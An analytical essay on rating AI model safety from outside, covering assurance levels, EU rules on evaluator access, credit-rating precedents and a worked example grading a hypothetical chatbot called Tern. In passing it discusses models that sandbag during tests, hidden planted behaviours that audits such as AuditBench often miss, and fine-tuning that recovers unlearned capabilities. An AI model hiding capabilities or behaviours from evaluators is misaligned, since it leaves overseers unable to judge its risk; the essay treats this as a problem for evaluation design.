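Combining a safety score and the confidence in it into one number would hide which of the two is low. Suppose a rating scheme multiplies a safety score out of 100 by a confidence factor between 0 and 1. A model that scores 90 with a factor of 0.6 gets 54, and so does one that scores 60 with a factor of 0.9. The first may be a good model that nobody has examined closely, so a buyer could reasonably pay for more tests. The second is a mediocre model that evaluators already understand well, so more tests would probably change little.

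Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its assurance level separately from its conclusions, along with the scope and the reasoning. A grade based on outputs needs two assurance levels, one for its lower boundary and one for its upper, because the evidence for each can differ greatly. A report on a model that passes every level 3 hacking test could say "at least level 3: high assurance; below level 4: not established". Labelling the whole grade "moderate assurance" would understate the evidence for the first claim and overstate it for the second.

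### What European rules ask of developers

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, makes access for outside evaluators part of risk assessment. Developers who sign it agree to give evaluation teams "adequate access", including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits, reasoning traces and the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act.

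The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match AL1, AL2 and AL3 to these three standards. This is their own reading, and they acknowledge that the Code leaves room for disagreement. They also treat 20 business days as a requirement, but the Code gives it as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. A developer could therefore argue that a particular test needs less time.

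Two exemptions let a developer do without outside evaluators. The first applies if the developer has searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, although it must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second applies if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which is a relative grade that benchmark scores alone cannot justify. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant capability benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could materially raise the risk. The developer must also have enough visibility into the reference model. The Code assumes that it has this for its own models, but for other models only if it has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters.

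After release, signatories give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest mitigations, unless the "similarly safe" exemption applies. These evaluators have considerably more than output access. They are also freer to publish than METR was with its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had to approve. If the evaluators follow the developer's disclosure policy, the developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

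Developers choose the number of grades under the Code. They may estimate a risk with a word such as "moderate", a matrix, or ranges of probability and damage in euros. For the main systemic risks, they must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must also add a safety margin that accounts for the past accuracy of similar assessments and for uncertainties such as poor elicitation, but the Code doesn't specify the size of that margin.

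An evaluator who can only prompt a model may need a safety margin so large that it leaves no realistic way to pass. On the biology test that Che and colleagues used, fine-tuning raised one unlearned model's score 38 points above the best that any input method had reached. If a risk tier begins at 60%, the evaluator would have to require a score below 22% to cover that gap, but guessing alone gives 25%. The original Llama model needed no margin for this source of error, because fine-tuning didn't raise its score above what prompts had reached. The right margin depends on how the developer trained the model, which an outsider with a customer's API key doesn't know.

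### What changed in 2026

In 2026, official rules became more precise mainly about the regulator's own access. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may evaluate a model when the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August.

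A separate regulation governs how these evaluations work. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives its start date as 10 August and lists technical access and the selection of independent experts among its subjects. The European Commission notes in the regulation's opening that it can request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* and MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* report that the draft also covered model weights and infrastructure, which on paper is close to white-box access.

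Only the Commission and the experts it appoints have these powers, so a rating firm that tests a model through a public API can't use them. The powers also don't determine what a signatory must provide to the evaluators it brings in under the Code. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about who is qualified and independent enough to do this work. Its *Call for participants* invites experts to discuss "embedded evaluations". Both concern who evaluates and how, but the depth of "appropriate" access still seems to depend on the Code's general wording.

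An evaluator embedded in a company might read raw logs and attend release meetings, or might use the same API as before under a stricter confidentiality agreement. Laboratories' pledges to embed outside evaluators, and audit laws such as the one in Illinois, therefore need checking against the same lists. Reasoning traces, a helpful-only version, statements about internal tests and a month of work would come close to AL1. Grey-box access, sample logs, interviews across several teams and several months would come close to AAL-2. Auditors who check only whether a company follows its own published safety framework may learn little about where the model belongs on a risk scale.

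### How accountants and credit agencies handle thin evidence

Auditors change the form of their conclusion when they have less evidence. For reasonable assurance, an auditor tests records in some depth and gives a positive opinion that the accounts present a fair picture. For limited assurance, the auditor does less, mostly asking questions and checking whether the figures make sense together, and concludes only that nothing has come to light to suggest the accounts are wrong. The AAL-1 example about cyberattacks uses the limited-assurance form.

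Auditing standards also treat missing evidence differently from bad findings. An auditor who cannot get important records qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, and reserves an adverse opinion for accounts that contain serious errors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite auditing standards, but those standards are milder than the phrase suggests. Applied to an AI model, the standards would support reporting "not established" in place of a grade, but not lowering the grade because the developer refused access.

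Credit rating agencies have done the opposite with unsolicited ratings, which the borrower has neither asked for nor paid for. The agencies usually base these ratings on public information alone, but they use the same scale of about 20 grades as for paying clients, whose managers they can question in private. This is the nearest precedent for grading a closed AI model finely from outside.

Unsolicited credit ratings have tended to be lower than solicited ones. *Are Unsolicited Credit Ratings Biased Downward?* (Poon, 2003) found this for firms in 15 countries rated by Standard & Poor's, even after allowing for differences in their finances. Researchers disagree about the reason. Strong borrowers may be more willing to request a rating, agencies may be cautious about what they can't see, or agencies may be pressuring borrowers to pay.

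In *Is There a Difference Between Solicited and Unsolicited Bank Ratings and, If So, Why?*, Van Roy (2013) studied Asian banks rated by Fitch. He attributed the gap between solicited and unsolicited ratings to the agency's reliance on public information. Better banks' greater willingness to request ratings did not seem to explain it. Bannier, Behr and Güttler (2010) checked ratings against later defaults in *Rating Opaque Borrowers*. If unsolicited ratings are too harsh, borrowers with those ratings should default less often than borrowers with solicited ratings of the same letter. For banks, they found a downward bias that grew with the bank's opacity, as would be expected if the agency were being cautious. For industrial firms, self-selection could account for some of the difference.

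*The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings* (Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia, 2014) presents a theoretical model in which the threat of an unfavourable unsolicited rating lets an agency charge higher fees. Unsolicited ratings in the model are lower on average but unbiased, because borrowers who would get a favourable rating all pay for one and only the weaker ones are left. A lower average for unsolicited ratings is therefore compatible with an accurate scale, with excessive caution and with an agency that profits from the threat.

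A rating agency that lowers every opaque bank by one grade may still rank those banks correctly among themselves. But a "B" based on public information then means a lower chance of default than a "B" based on private meetings, and a reader who sees only the letter can't tell which it is. AI evaluators who lowered output-only grades as a precaution would create the same ambiguity unless they published their level of access beside each grade.

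### Four rules applied to one model

Suppose a company offers a chatbot called Tern only through an API, and an evaluator with output access measures its violation rate and its hacking ability. The violation rate on a private pool of prompts is graded A below 0.1%, B from 0.1% to 0.3%, C from 0.3% to 1%, D from 1% to 3% and E above that. People check every flagged reply and confirm 30 violations in 12,000 replies, an estimated rate of 0.25% with a 95% interval from 0.17% to 0.36%. Hacking ability is graded from 1 to 5, with 5 the most dangerous. Tern completes the level 3 tasks and fails everything at level 4. An evaluator who published only the best estimates would give Tern a B and a 3.

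| Rule | Violation rate | Hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Merge neighbouring grades | B/C | 3/4 |
| Publish a range of grades | B to C | 3 to 5 |
| Bar the best grade | B | 3 |
| Keep the scale and add a confidence label | B, fairly high confidence | 3, low confidence |

Merging grades works for Tern's violation rate because the whole interval fits between 0.1% and 1%, but this is partly luck. If the evaluator had merged A with B and C with D, the boundary at 0.3% would have remained, and Tern's interval crosses it. Any boundary that remains after merging will cause the same problem for models close to it. For hacking, "3/4" still implies that Tern is below level 5, which its failures at level 4 don't establish. Only merging every level from 3 upward would be safe, and that is the same as reporting level 3 as a minimum.

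A range can be as wide as the evidence for each model requires. "B to C" covers the interval, and "3 to 5" shows that the evaluator has found a minimum but no maximum. If Tern had failed every task, its grade would be "1 to 5", which is correct but useless to a buyer. Ranges are harder to use in a contract because a rule such as "B or better" must specify which end counts. For a safety decision, that should normally be the worse end, so Tern would fail the rule even though its best estimate is a B. A model graded "4 to 5" has a higher minimum than Tern, but the ranges overlap, so they do not show which model is more capable.

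A rule that bars the best grade would not change Tern's grades, because Tern is far from earning it. The evaluator would still publish a B and a 3 without adequate support for their upper boundaries. The rule is also too strict for models with very few violations, because a large enough test can justify claiming a violation rate below 0.1% on the tested pool with output access alone. For capability, the rule would move a model that fails every hacking task from level 1 to level 2, which falsely implies that it can do level 2 tasks. The evaluator should instead leave the grade blank, as an accountant would.

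The reason for the rule is still a good one where the best grade implies that something is absent. Suppose a share π of all models deserves a label and the evaluator wants the label to be right in a share τ of cases. Let Λ be how many times more likely a deserving model is to get it than an undeserving one. By Bayes' rule, the evaluator needs

Λ ≥ [τ / (1 − τ)] × [(1 − π) / π].

Let Λ be how many times more likely a model with no hidden behaviour is to pass an audit than a model with one. If four in five models have no hidden behaviour and a label of "none" should be right 95% of the time, Λ must be at least 4.75. Chat alone missed the planted behaviour in 64.5% of AuditBench runs, so its Λ is 1/0.645, or about 1.55, if it never raises a false alarm. The best tool in AuditBench gives about 2.4. An audit with no false alarms would have to catch about 79% of hidden behaviours to justify the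 label. The evaluator would be right to bar the label for both methods, and could allow it for any method that reached 4.75.

*When AAA Satisfies Nothing* (2026) uses ratios of this kind to examine the top credit grade before the 2008 financial crisis. It cites an official estimate that about 83% of the mortgage-backed securities that Moody's rated Aaa in 2006 were later downgraded. For the worst-performing segment, it uses a failure rate of 90%. If half of the securities in that segment had deserved the label, the achieved ratio would be about 0.11, meaning that undeserving securities were roughly nine times as likely to get the label as deserving ones. That figure comes from hindsight and may reflect bad modelling more than a lack of information. Issuers had also requested and paid for these ratings, which suggests that the top grade can be unreliable even when an evaluator has good access.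 An AI evaluator at AL3 would also have to show that it can tell deserving systems from undeserving ones.

A confidence label keeps the most detail. For the violation rate, the evaluator can calculate that confidence. If every rate is equally plausible before the test, there is about an 82% chance that Tern's rate on the pool lies within B, and nearly all the remaining probability falls in C. No similar calculation exists for hacking, because the uncertainty comes from elicitation and possible sandbagging. "Low confidence" there is a judgement, and it doesn't show that Tern may be more capable than level 3 but can't be less. The label is also easy to lose, since a buyer copying "3, low confidence" into a spreadsheet may record only the "3".

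For Tern, a range is the least likely to mislead, because a reader can't drop the uncertainty without changing what the evaluator published. The evaluator should still state the access behind it. "3 to 5, output access only" shows that deeper access might narrow the range. If an AL2 evaluation gave the same result, fine-tuning would already have failed to narrow it.

### What coarser grades lose

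Merging grades can discard differences that the evidence supports. Two models with violation rates of 0.12% and 0.9% would produce about 14 and 108 violations in 12,000 replies, far too large a difference to be due to chance. On the merged scale they get the same grade, although the second fails 7.5 times as often. The evaluator can preserve the difference by publishing the rates and their intervals next to the grade, but many readers will look only at the grade.

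Coarse grades also change what developers gain from improving a model. On the original scale, a company whose model has a rate of 0.9% can earn a better grade by getting it below 0.3%. On the merged scale, the rate has to fall ninefold, to below 0.1%, and the company may decide that the better grade is out of reach. A competitor at 1.05% can move up with a trivial improvement. That competitor also has more reason to tune its model to the test, since crossing each remaining boundary affects its reputation more. Ranges help a little, because a developer can sometimes remove the worse grade from its range by improving the model or giving the evaluator better evidence.

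The strongest objection is that a model can look riskier just because its developer restricts access. Of two equally capable models, one might get "3 to 4" because its developer grants AL2 access, and the other "3 to 5" because it is available only through a public API. A buyer who goes by the worse end of the range will prefer the first, even though the second developer may have good reasons to refuse AL2 access. Charnock and colleagues accept that an evaluator with access to fine-tuning and safety filters could leak ways around the safeguards, though they think companies can probably manage that risk.

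The wider range still accurately reflects what the evaluator knows, and the buyer is the one harmed if the model turns out to be a 5. It also gives developers a reason to grant more access. The penalty becomes unfair when the evaluator treats missing access as evidence of danger and publishes a 5 instead of "3 to 5". There is also a conflict of interest, as in the dispute over unsolicited credit ratings, because a firm that sells deeper evaluations profits if its output-only grades look bad. Brundage and colleagues recommend that payment never depend on an audit's results, but they warn that an auditor may still soften its findings in the hope of future work. A firm that grades without permission could reduce the opposite suspicion, that it grades harshly to win clients, by publishing its rule for missing access in advance and applying it to clients and non-clients alike.

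Open-weight models are a problem for any ranking that rewards access for its own sake. Anyone can fine-tune them or read their activations, so an evaluator can reach much of AL3 without asking the developer. The range for such a model may well be narrower than for a closed one. A ranking that rewarded narrower ranges would move the model up because of the same openness that lets an attacker remove its safeguards.
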